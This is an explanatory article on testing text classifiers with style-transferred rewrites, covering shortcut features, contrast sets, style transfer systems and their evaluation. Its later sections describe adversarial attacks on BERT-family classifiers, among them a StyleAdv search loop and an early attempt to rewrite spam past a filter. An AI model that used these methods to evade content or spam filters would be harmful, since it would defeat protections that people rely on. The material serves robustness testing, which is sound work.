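# Testing text classifiers with style-transferred text: adversarial rewrites and contrast sets

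## What it means to test a classifier with rewritten text

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text a label from a fixed set. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative, filter spam, flag hate speech and file news stories by topic. The usual measure of their quality is accuracy, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which properties of a text the model used. To find out, researchers rewrite test texts, often automatically, and compare the answers that the model under test, called the target classifier, gives before and after. Some rewrites preserve the correct label, so the answer should stay the same, while others change the correct label, so the answer should change with it.

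A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative. For the restaurant review "The food took an hour and arrived cold," the correct label is negative.

### What a classifier learns from labelled examples

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its answers match the labels on a large collection of examples, so the model can pick up any pattern in the words that improves the match. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, describe how the model learns which documents are likely to be labelled "positive", when the developer wants to know what conveys a document's sentiment.

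Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, satisfied customers mostly wrote politely and angry ones bluntly. Polite wording then predicts the positive label without making a review positive. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, or a spurious feature. Kaushik and colleagues identify these features with a test borrowed from causal reasoning, which is to change only the feature and check whether the label still applies. For example, a complaint about cold food is still negative after a thank-you is added.

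An ordinary test set will rarely expose this, because developers usually make one by randomly splitting a single collection into a training part and a test part. If 95% of the reviews follow the pattern, a model that used only politeness would score about 95%. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out data contain the same biases as the training data. A known case comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs labelled "entailment", in either the training or the test data. A model can gain accuracy from those words without comparing the two sentences.

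Writing style can play the same part. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted a style shortcut by having the language model Llama 2 rewrite texts in a formal or casual register, depending on the label. One-star Yelp reviews were never formal, five-star reviews always were, and the probability of a formal rewrite rose by 25 percentage points with each star. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on the rewritten texts. Its accuracy on Yelp was 60.8% when the test texts followed the planted pattern and 41.5% when the researchers reversed it. On Go Emotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2%. Larger Llama models trained on the same data generally lost less performance, but the amount varied. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's performance barely dropped on Yelp,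 while its F1 score on Go Emotions (averaged over the labels) halved, from 0.71 to 0.35.

Both versions of the test used the same two kinds of rewritten text as the training data, so unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the fall. But the planted link was probably far stronger than most natural ones. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn style as a shortcut and that a test drawn from the same source as the training data will hide this. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary data.

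### Style and content

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) gives the standard distinction between what a text conveys (its content) and how it conveys it (its style). Style transfer is the automatic rewriting of a text to change its style. A system receives a text and a desired attribute, such as "polite", and produces a restyled text. Troiano and colleagues list three criteria for success: the restyled text shows the new attribute, keeps the content, and reads as if a person had written it.

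A polite version of the complaint might read: "Thank you for having us. I am sorry to mention it, but the food took an hour and arrived cold." This version keeps the hour's wait and the cold food but adds gratitude and an apology. In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had people rate the politeness of requests between Wikipedia editors, and found that both additions are markers of politeness. On a scale where the average request scores 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87 and those with an apology 0.36. Requests containing positive words also scored slightly above average, and those containing negative words slightly below. So politeness and positive sentiment share some vocabulary, and a sentiment classifier could plausibly confuse them.

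Researchers in this field use the word "style" more loosely than linguists do. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Text Style Transfer* that a style is, in practice, whatever attribute the available collections of text have labels for, and that sentiment and formality are the two most popular. A system that turns a positive review into a negative one therefore counts as a style transfer system, although Hu and colleagues concede that the label is arguable. Troiano and colleagues are more sceptical. They observe that "this restaurant has awesome pizza" and "this restaurant has awful pizza" are intuitively alike in style and differ in meaning. Researchers have nonetheless kept the name, so a study of "style transfer" may involve rewrites that preserve meaning or rewrites that reverse it, a difference that is decisive for testing a classifier.

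### One complaint, two rewrites

The polite complaint is a label-preserving rewrite: for a sentiment classifier, the correct label is negative before and after. Now change the facts and leave the tone alone: "The food came in minutes and arrived hot." The correct label becomes positive, which makes this a label-changing rewrite. Three crude rules, standing in for three badly trained classifiers, give these answers:

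| Text | Correct label | Polite wording means positive | Always negative | "Cold" means negative, otherwise positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original complaint | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Polite complaint | negative | positive (wrong) | negative | negative |
| Quick, hot food | positive | negative (wrong) | negative (wrong) | positive |

All three rules classify the original correctly. The politeness rule fails on the polite complaint because it responds to the courtesies, which it should ignore. It also fails on the sentence about quick, hot food, because it misses praise that contains no courtesies. The rule that always outputs "negative" gives the same answer however a complaint is restyled, so a tester who used only label-preserving rewrites of complaints would find no fault in it.

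Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two failures fickleness (the classifier changes its answer when the correct label stays the same) and obstinacy (it keeps its answer when the correct label changes). They also found that reducing one can increase the other. When they trained BERT to withstand synonym substitutions on a sentence-pair task like SNLI's, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks, which change the correct label, rose from 56% to 63%.

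CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes the same division. Its invariance tests apply changes that preserve the label, and its directional tests apply changes that should move the prediction in a known direction. In late 2019 they tried both on Google's commercial sentiment service, using tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another altered the prediction in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative sentence such as "You are lame" made the sentiment score more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needed labelled tweets, since each compares predictions before and after the change. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of change to large language models.

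Keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. "The food took two hours and arrived cold" describes a worse evening than the original does, but its label is still negative. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) makes the general point that a change of meaning can preserve the label or change it.

A classifier may mislabel the polite complaint for reasons other than its politeness. The rewriting system may have changed the meaning. If it had produced "Thank you for a lovely dinner, well worth the wait", the answer "positive" would be correct. The restyled text may also be unlike anything in the training data. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model learned from and those it is later given. One way to separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting is a generic paraphrase control, in which the same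 system rewrites the same texts without any style instruction. If the classifier fails just as often on these paraphrases, politeness is probably not the cause.

### The formal definitions

Write *f* for the target classifier, *x* for a text and *y* for its correct label, and suppose that the classifier gets the original right, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. An adversarial example, in the definition of Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, is an altered text *x′* that meets two conditions:

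- the correct label of *x′* is still *y*;
- *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

The polite complaint is an adversarial example for the politeness rule. (Chen and colleagues extend the term to label-changing cases as well; here it keeps the narrower sense.)

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which at least one rewrite makes the classifier err. If *A* is the set of attacked texts and *R*(*x*) is the set of rewrites tried on *x*, the rate is the number of texts *x* in *A* for which some *x′* in *R*(*x*) gives *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, divided by the size of *A*. Here *f*(*x′*) is the classifier's answer for the rewrite, and *y* is the label of the original text. Trying more rewrites per text can raise the rate but not lower it. Because the formula compares the new answer with the original label, using it assumes that the rewrite preserved that label. Validity, the share of rewrites that people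 judge to have the assumed label, is a separate measure used to check this assumption.

Gardner and colleagues define contrast sets using texts close to *x*. For a distance measure *d* and a small threshold ε, the local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all pairs (*x′*, *y′*) with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *y′* is the correct label of *x′*. A contrast set is any sample of these pairs, usually chosen so that *y′* ≠ *y*. In practice, experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, make small edits by hand without computing a distance. They don't consult the target classifier, since seeing its outputs would bias the set towards one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues estimated that a thousand examples take about a person-week. They thought the work would be hard to automate, because a program that can edit a text to change its correct label must more or less be able to do the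 task already. Language models have since made automation practical. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edited SNLI examples, a tenth of which the researchers checked by hand. People can also write such edits for training. The original training data combined with minimally edited copies that have the opposite label is what Kaushik and colleagues call counterfactually augmented data.

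Contrast consistency, a much stricter measure than accuracy, is the share of contrast sets in which the classifier gets every text right, including the original. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, Gardner and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the edited examples, but got every text right in only 59.0% of the 70 sets. The sets averaged about five edits. If every set had contained exactly five edits and the errors had fallen at random, consistency would have been around 16%, so the errors seem to cluster in particular sets. Consistency tends to fall as sets grow, which is one reason to be wary of comparing it across datasets.

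Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. The correct label stays the same in an adversarial example but usually changes in a contrast set. An attacker also keeps the rewrites that fool a particular classifier, while the writer of a contrast set chooses edits without checking whether they fool it. Attack success rates and contrast set accuracy are therefore not comparable, because the first reflects the worst of many attempts on each text and the second covers every edit the writers made, including those the classifier handles easily.

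### The task decides which kind a rewrite is

Qi and colleagues describe style as irrelevant to most language-processing tasks, which is fair for many labels. If the task is to tell restaurant reviews from hotel reviews, the original complaint, its polite version and the report of quick, hot food all have the same label, so both rewrites are label-preserving. In rudeness detection, the effects of the two rewrites can be the reverse of those in the sentiment task, because making the complaint polite may change the correct label but changing cold food to hot does not.

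Politeness classification is one such task. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained classifiers to separate polite from impolite requests, and *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) uses the same corpus with the labels "polite" and "rude". Very small edits matter in this task. Requests with "please" in mid-sentence ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49 on the politeness scale, while those that opened with it ("Please do not remove warnings") averaged −0.30. A tester who treated the position of "please" as harmless variation might mark correct answers as errors.

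Sometimes the label is too unclear to settle the question. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the least polite quarter of the Wikipedia requests and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two quarters between. Fine-grained labels cause a similar problem. A polite rewrite of the cold-food complaint is still clearly negative if the only labels are positive and negative, but on a five-star scale it might be labeled two stars where the blunt version was labeled one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the middling reviews in their data.

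### What a passed test leaves open

The rule that labels any text containing "cold" as negative and everything else as positive got all three restaurant texts right, so its consistency on a contrast set made of those texts is perfect. It would still label "The lemonade was ice cold, just as we like it" as negative. A tester could add that sentence to the set, but some slightly more elaborate bad rule would still classify every text correctly.

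Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a classifier's decision boundary is wrong near a text, but it cannot confirm that the boundary is correct there, because no one can label every text in the neighbourhood. Ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limitation. Performance on a contrast set is therefore an upper bound on how well the classifier does around the original text. An attack success rate is instead a lower bound on the share of texts that some rewrite would turn into an error, provided that the successful rewrites are valid.

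## How texts are rewritten in another style

A rewriting system can leave the style unchanged, alter the meaning, or produce text that nobody would write. Which failure is most likely depends on how the system works. The obvious way to build one is to train a model on pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles, but such pairs are scarce because, as Troiano and colleagues observe, writers hardly ever produce them. Most researchers have instead used separate collections of unmatched sentences, such as one of polite sentences and one of other sentences. Older methods work around this shortage of pairs. Large language models mostly avoid it because they can rewrite a text when instructed to, without special training on the style.

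### Replacing the words that carry the attribute

The sentiment of a sentence often depends on only a few words. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) built a system on this observation in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*. They explain it with the example of making the sentence "The chicken was delicious" negative.

The system starts by deleting the words that make the sentence positive. To find them, it computes a salience score for every phrase *u* of up to four words and each sentiment *v*:

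*s*(*u*, *v*) = (count of *u* in sentences with sentiment *v* + λ) / (count of *u* in all other sentences + λ)

The constant λ, which the researchers set to 1, keeps the score finite when a phrase never occurs in text of the other style. On Yelp reviews, a phrase counts as a marker of a sentiment if its score exceeds 15. A word that occurred 159 times in positive sentences and 9 times in negative ones would score (159 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 16 and qualify. "Delicious" is one such marker, and deleting it leaves "The chicken was".

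Next, the system searches the negative reviews for a sentence whose non-sentiment words resemble the remaining words, and takes its negative markers. This helps it pick a suitable word, because negative sentences about chicken are more likely to contain "bland" than "rude". A neural network then combines the remaining words with the retrieved markers into a new sentence, such as "The chicken was bland". It can move a marker or add small words to keep the sentence grammatical.

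The network learns by rebuilding each training sentence from that sentence's content words and markers, so it is trained without pairs of opposite sentences. Because the content words and markers always fit together, the network could succeed by just putting them back in place. To discourage this, Li and colleagues altered each marker with a probability of 10%, for example from "was very rude" to "very rude".

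Human raters judged 29% of the system's Yelp rewrites successful, which required them to be grammatical, keep the content and have the new sentiment. The rate was 14% for the best of three earlier systems and 75% for people who rewrote the same sentences. Part of the gap arises because the system treats sentiment words and content words as separate. The human writers kept only 61% of the words that the system treats as content. Many of their changes to these words were unimportant, but some revealed mistakes by the system. For instance, it had treated "old" as content, but a writer changed it to "new" to reverse the sentiment.

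### Adding words to a neutral sentence

Deleting style markers works only if the sentence has some. Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Politeness Transfer*, give the example "send me the data", in which no word marks a lack of politeness. The polite version only adds words: "could you please send me the data". In their collection, the words typical of the most polite sentences were courtesies, while those typical of the least polite were mostly content words. Deleting the typical words of non-polite sentences would therefore remove what the sentences were about.

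A system called tag and generate uses two models to make sentences more polite. The tagger inserts a placeholder wherever a polite phrase could go, and the generator replaces the placeholders with words. The tagger's training data come only from polite sentences. For example, removing the polite phrase from "could you please send me the data" leaves "send me the data". The tagger receives this as input and learns to output the same sentence with a placeholder in front. The generator learns to turn the sentence with the placeholder back into the polite original. Each placeholder also records its position, because one at the start usually becomes something like "Would it be possible", while a later one may become "thanks" or "sorry".

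For sentiment, where positive and negative texts both contain style markers, a variant of the tagger replaces the markers it finds. Madaan and colleagues tested both variants on two tasks and used a classifier to check whether the rewrites had the target style. On Yelp sentiment, replacing markers succeeded in 86.6% of cases and adding them in 53.2%. Adding markers worked better for turning factual image captions into romantic or humorous ones, a task that also starts from neutral text. It succeeded in 93.2% of cases, compared with 84.5% for replacing.

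Human raters scored the system's polite rewrites 3.6 out of 5 for keeping the content and 3.7 for grammar. The older "delete, retrieve and generate" system scored 2.9 and 2.0. The newer system turned "What happened to my personal station?" into "could you please let me know what happened to my personal station?", while the older one produced "what happened to my mother to my co???". But some rewrites that the researchers present as successes change the meaning. "Yes, go ahead and remove it" became "yes, we can go ahead and remove it", which changes who does the removing. The polite sentences came from emails at the energy company Enron, and the test sentences were requests, so the results may not carry over to restaurant reviews.

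### Paraphrasing first, then restoring a style

Many styles differ from one another in vocabulary, word order and grammar, so a list of phrases can't capture them. A sentence in the style of the King James Bible, for example, differs from a tweet in all three. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) handles such styles with a system called Style Transfer via Paraphrasing (STRAP), which rewrites a sentence in plain wording and then rewrites the plain version in the chosen style.

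To train the second step, the researchers need pairs of plain and styled sentences, which they make themselves. They start with a collection in one style, say biblical verses, and run each verse *x* through a paraphrasing model to get a plainer version *z*. The pairs (*z*, *x*) are called pseudo-parallel, since a machine wrote one side. A second model, the inverse paraphraser, then learns to produce *x* from *z*. Its target is always genuine text, so it learns the style from real examples even when the paraphrase is clumsy. The researchers train one such model for each style. To rewrite a new sentence *s* in style *j*, they compute

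*s′* = inverse_*j*(paraphrase(*s*))

The method depends on a paraphraser that removes most of the original style. Krishna and colleagues began with 50 million sentence pairs produced by machine translation and kept only 75,000, in which the two sentences had similar meanings but shared few words and ordered them differently. They trained a classifier to tell eleven styles apart, and it correctly classified 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the paraphrases. A classifier retrained on paraphrases reached 65.8%, so some style survives. Even so, when the researchers skipped the paraphraser in a test on formality and fed sentences straight to the inverse paraphraser, the share of rewrites with the target style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

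One of their failures shows both steps. The first step paraphrased the Shakespearean line "Have you importuned him by any means?" as "did you ever try to import him?", and the second turned that into "hast thou ever tried to import him?" The style is right, but the paraphraser replaced "importune" (to pester) with "import", and the second model could not recover the lost meaning. In another case, the rewrite changed a machine made of "little straws of carbon" into one made of straw.

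Such errors were still much less common than in earlier systems. Human raters accepted 76% of STRAP's formality rewrites as paraphrases of the source, compared with at most 24% for the two earlier systems. When the classifier had to choose among all eleven styles, though, it assigned only 48.4% of the rewrites to the intended style. Each new style also requires training another model and, as *ParaGuide* (2023) notes, a large amount of text in that style.

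### Prompting a language model

Researchers now usually rewrite text by giving a language model an instruction, the simplest kind of which names a tone. For polite rewrites, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses a prompt that calls for text that is "respectful, considerate, with greetings or gratitude" and has the same meaning. This wording matters when testing a sentiment classifier because a request for gratitude can lead the model to add thanks that the writer never gave, and enough thanks can make a complaint sound like a compliment.

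Current models are good at rewriting text in a broad tone, such as polite or formal. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, make impolite email sentences polite and informal sentences formal. Three people rated each rewrite for style on a scale from 1 to 5. All the polite rewrites and 99% of the formal ones averaged at least 3, or "fair". These figures cover only style, because the researchers had deliberately put content errors into half of the rewrites.

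Prompting also makes it faster to build collections of rewrites. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Pay Attention to Your Tone*, used GPT-3.5 to create PoliteRewrite, a dataset of impolite sentences paired with polite versions. Reviewers accepted or corrected the model's rewrites in batches, and the researchers retrained the model on the results after each batch. By the end, reviewers accepted about half of the rewrites unchanged and improved another fifth. They discarded most of the rest because the content was sensitive or the sentence unsuitable. The time needed for 100 sentences fell from 40 minutes to 3. The dataset has 10,000 reviewed pairs and 100,000 unreviewed ones.

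PoliteRewrite has two drawbacks as a test for sentiment classifiers. Wang and colleagues kept only source sentences that a sentiment classifier labelled negative, then had GPT-3.5 pick out the impolite ones. The dataset therefore contains little politely worded praise and few complaints that the classifier missed. The rewrites also soften the criticism. For example, "The title is horrible" became "I think the title could be improved", and "I hate that it's not in vanilla" became "I wish it were in vanilla". Some readers might consider the last rewrite neutral, and only human judgements of the label can settle that.

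A prompt can also name a publisher, as researchers do when they restyle news to test fake news detectors. If a style is hard to describe, the prompt can include a sample of writing to imitate. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) compares several ways of using such samples with a small Llama model. In one example, the model had to imitate various Reddit users while rewriting a comment that the footballer Marco Verratti is "practically untouchable" because his club won't sell him.

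The most basic prompt asks the model to imitate the sample. An earlier method, STYLL, has the model rewrite the source neutrally, list adjectives that describe the sample, and then apply them. Yang and Carpuat instead ask the model to analyse the sample's register, the features of language that vary with the situation, using categories from the linguist Douglas Biber. STYLL's most frequent adjectives for the Reddit samples were "sarcastic", "informal" and "humorous", while register analysis gave "informal", "conversational" and "colloquial". One STYLL rewrite described Verratti as the "bread and butter of the team", praise that was not in the original. Register analysis kept the facts and added fillers such as "oh man". This is a considerable advantage in a sentiment test, because sarcasm can reverse the apparent sentiment of a sentence.

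The basic prompt failed differently, by copying the sample. When methods were tested on simplifying medical abstracts in the style of a sample, its output had a word-overlap score of 0.86 with the sample, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods. Such output can get a high style score even though it is about a different subject from the source. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) reports the same pattern for Reddit authors. With a Llama model, the basic prompt had an overlap score of 0.59, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the other methods. Its output was also the least similar in meaning to the source.

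Register analysis didn't fully preserve meaning either. When changing formality, Yang and Carpuat's two versions of the method scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on an automatic measure of shared meaning, while the basic prompt scored between 0.33 and 0.38. Human rewrites scored between 0.78 and 0.88, about the same as unchanged copies. Changing formality evidently doesn't have to lower the score, so the methods' lower scores probably reflect real losses of meaning.

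Larger models lose less, but they still have trouble imitating individual styles. In *HyperStyler* (2026), people compared each rewrite with its source and chose the one closer to a target author's style. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.47, and HyperStyler, a system trained for this purpose, scored 0.61. Their scores for preserving content were almost the same, at 1.17 and 1.15. If the style score is the share of comparisons that the rewrite won, GPT-5.4's rewrites were no closer to the author's style than the source texts were. Testers can therefore rely on a prompted model more for a polite or formal style than for the style of a particular person.

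### Checking style, meaning and fluency

People can't read every rewrite in a large test, so researchers usually score style strength, similarity of meaning, and fluency automatically. They measure style strength as the share of rewrites that a trained classifier assigns to the target style. They measure similarity of meaning by comparing each rewrite with its source, either by counting shared words and phrases, as BLEU does, or by calculating the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability.

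Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested these checks against human ratings in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*. They also tested GPT-4, prompting it to rate the same properties. The table gives the correlations for two English tasks, sentiment reversal and detoxification (rewriting toxic text as inoffensive text). A value of 1 means perfect agreement with people, and 0 means none.

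| Property | Automatic check | Sentiment reversal | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style strength | Style classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Style strength | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of meaning | BLEU | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Similarity of meaning | Cosine similarity | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Similarity of meaning | GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | Perplexity (GPT-2) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

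GPT-4 is clearly the better judge of style. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same job correlated with human judgments at only 0.16 and 0.20, so the advantage depends on which model is prompted. GPT-4's advantage is less clear for meaning, because cosine similarity beat it on one of the two tasks.

Pauli and colleagues suggest that simple similarity scores can look good because, in most existing data, the successful rewrites happen to stay close to the source and the bad ones stray from it. They built a test set without this coincidence, in which each source has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content and another that changes little but contains an error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the first has the "Great Presidents" strengthening "important ties over lunch", while the second has the Chinese president lunching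 with the Brazilian first lady. A measure of shared words gives the second a higher score. On the whole set, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −0.17 and cosine similarity's was 0.01, whereas a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.82. The set exaggerates how often changes in style and changes in content conflict, but it shows that a measure of whether meaning is preserved must take the intended style into account.

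How researchers combine the three scores also matters. Krishna and colleagues describe a fake system that copies its input about half the time and otherwise outputs a random sentence in the target style. The copies score perfectly on meaning, and the random sentences score perfectly on style. If every sentence is fluent and each kind makes up exactly half of the output, the averages are 0.5 for style, 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency. Their geometric mean is a respectable 0.63, although no sentence has been restyled. Scored this way on real formality data, the fake system got 58.9 out of 100, slightly ahead of two serious systems at 58.7 and 58.5.

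The remedy is to multiply the scores for each sentence before averaging:

*J* = average over all *x* of style(*x*) × meaning(*x*) × fluency(*x*)

When the scores are combined sentence by sentence, a copy scores zero because it lacks the target style, and a random sentence scores close to zero because it doesn't share the original's meaning. The fake system dropped to 7.3, while two real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6 and a third, STRAP, scored 45.5. Only 3 of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed combined the scores this way. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that researchers have still tested few of the automatic measures against human judgement.

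### When the scoring classifier is fooled

Style strength is usually measured with another text classifier, which can rely on shortcuts just as the classifier being tested can. Madaan and colleagues showed this by adding "but overall it sucked" to positive Yelp sentences and "but overall it was perfect" to negative ones. The style classifier gave the target label to 91.3% of these sentences, compared with 86.6% of the outputs from their real system. The added phrases also scored higher on BLEU, 61.4 to 47.1, because they left the original sentence in place.

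The difficulty grows when the classifier helps to produce the rewrite. Some systems turn a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), calculate which small change to the vector would most increase the classifier's probability for the target style, make that change, and turn the result back into text. Fan, Li and Wei (2022) point out in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* that this closely resembles an attack on the classifier. The search may produce a sentence in the target style or one that the classifier mislabels, and researchers can't use the classifier's score to distinguish them because it is high in both cases.

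A milder version of the problem arises when the same classifier selects the training data and scores the rewrites, as in the politeness study by Madaan and colleagues. If their classifier had treated every sentence with "thanks" as polite, the system would have learned to add "thanks", and the classifier would have rated the results as polite. The human raters' average of 3.6 out of 5 for politeness is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on that classifier.

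Style classifiers may also respond to content. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measured this with a classifier that identifies who wrote a scientific abstract. The classifier was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. It was still right 31.0% of the time on abstracts with the same content in a neutral style. A rewriting system could therefore score 31% without imitating any author's style.

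These errors can carry over into the test of the target classifier. Suppose a tester generates several polite versions of each complaint and keeps the one that a politeness classifier scores highest. Politeness and positive sentiment share vocabulary, so this selection may favour versions that are more positive than the original complaint. If a sentiment classifier then labels them positive, the test counts errors even though the labels may be correct. Filtering can also hide errors. If the tester reverses the sentiment of reviews and uses a second sentiment classifier to discard rewrites that seem to have failed, the filter will also remove valid rewrites that this classifier gets wrong. A target classifier with the same weaknesses would have got them wrong too, so removing them makes it look more accurate than it is. Checking the rewrites with a different kind of model, such as a large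 language model, reduces the overlap in weaknesses, but people still need to check a sample.

### Choosing a method for a test

Adding words suits a label-preserving test of politeness because most of the sentence stays the same. If the classifier's output changes, the added polite phrases are the likely cause. However, the test covers only the phrases that the system has learned to insert.

STRAP suits broader style changes, such as turning reviews into tweets, when plenty of text in the target style is available. Because it may replace every word, a tester needs a control for the effects of paraphrasing itself. One option is to put each text through the same two steps but restore its original style instead of applying a new one.

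A prompted model is the most flexible choice and, for a common tone, usually the best. To make a control rewrite, the tester only has to delete the style instruction from the prompt. Asking for a "neutral" version is not equivalent, because neutrality is also a style and the model may remove courtesies from the original. If the tester supplies a writing sample, they also need to check the output for content copied from it.

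When delete, retrieve and generate is used to reverse sentiment, it belongs with label-changing tests. People would have to check every rewrite, because its success rate on Yelp is 29%, and researchers who build contrast sets now have generators designed to make smaller edits. It can't provide a label-preserving test of sentiment. A good classifier labels "The chicken was bland" negative, but this counts as an error in the attack success rate because the original was positive. If every rewrite of a set of positive reviews reversed the sentiment, the attack success rate would be 100% for a perfect classifier and 0% for one that labelled everything positive.

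## Attacks that search for a rewrite the classifier gets wrong

A single polite version of a complaint tests a classifier on one wording. To find out whether any wording would cause an error, a tester can produce many rewrites of the same text and submit them to the classifier one at a time until one gets the wrong label. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, even when the tester only wants to find faults.

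*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017), an early attempt, trained a neural network to rewrite spam emails, rewarding it when a rewrite lowered a filter's spam probability and stayed similar to the original. Most of the published examples raised the probability of "not spam" but left it well below the 50% needed for an error. As training continued, the network increasingly produced text that earned a high reward but was unrelated to the original message. Some outputs were strings of words from Enron's office email, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda", which the filter accepted because its decision depends only on which words occur. Every training run ended in repetitive nonsense within four passes through the data.

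### Five styles and fifty tries

StyleAdv, the attack that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the rewriting system unchanged and searches among its outputs. The system is STRAP, which paraphrases a text into plain wording and then into a chosen style. The researchers used five styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. For each test text that the target classifier gets right, the attack works as follows:

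1. STRAP rewrites the text in the different styles.
2. The target classifier labels the rewrites.
3. If at least one rewrite gets the wrong label, the attack has succeeded. If several do, the program keeps the one closest to the original according to Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences as vectors so that their similarity can be calculated.
4. If none does, STRAP starts again with a different random seed, which gives new wordings in the same styles.

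The attack stops after at most 50 queries to the classifier, enough for ten rounds of five styles. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose parameters are secret.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "an eye-opener" for people who know little about Pentecostal practices and "hell houses". The classifier correctly labelled the original and four of its five rewrites positive, but it labelled the tweet version negative. That version begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about pentacostal practices". The researchers consider it a fluent rewrite that keeps the meaning, although none of the five rewrites mentions hell houses. The other four may have been labelled positive because STRAP had added praise, turning "an eye-opener" into a "great eye-opener", so the tweet style may not have caused the error.

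The researchers attacked BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They trained each model on three tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, detecting hate speech, and sorting news into four topics. All nine classifiers were between 88% and 93% accurate on ordinary test data.

For comparison, the researchers ran two older attacks with the same limit of 50 queries. SCPN paraphrases a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. The other attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to represent a sentence as a vector, changes the vector slightly, and turns it back into text. The researchers managed to train the GAN only on the sentiment data. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

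| Task | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GAN | 26.4 | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| Sentiment | SCPN | 52.8 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Sentiment | StyleAdv | 91.5 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | StyleAdv | 51.3 | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| News topic | SCPN | 33.0 | 30.9 | 51.0 |
| News topic | StyleAdv | 58.4 | 80.7 | 89.5 |

StyleAdv had the highest success rate in every case, but style may not be the reason. STRAP and SCPN are different systems trained on different data, and their rewrites differ in quality as well as style. On the sentiment data, a grammar checker found just over one error per successful StyleAdv example and more than three per SCPN example. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have needed to compare against generic paraphrases, such as the output of STRAP's first step.

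Both attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues guess that abusive words dominate the classifier's decision and that a paraphrase can't easily replace them, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the low success rates are only partly reassuring. A classifier that reacts to abusive words alone would resist restyling, but it would also flag a text that quotes an insult to condemn it.

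### How many successes kept their label

Qi and colleagues checked validity on the sentiment task by having three people judge whether 200 successful examples from each attack kept the sentiment of their originals. By majority vote, 49.5% of StyleAdv's examples did, compared with 43% of SCPN's and 3% of the GAN's. With samples of this size, the difference between StyleAdv and SCPN could easily be chance. About half of StyleAdv's apparent successes were judged not to have kept the original sentiment, so they don't show that the classifier made an error.

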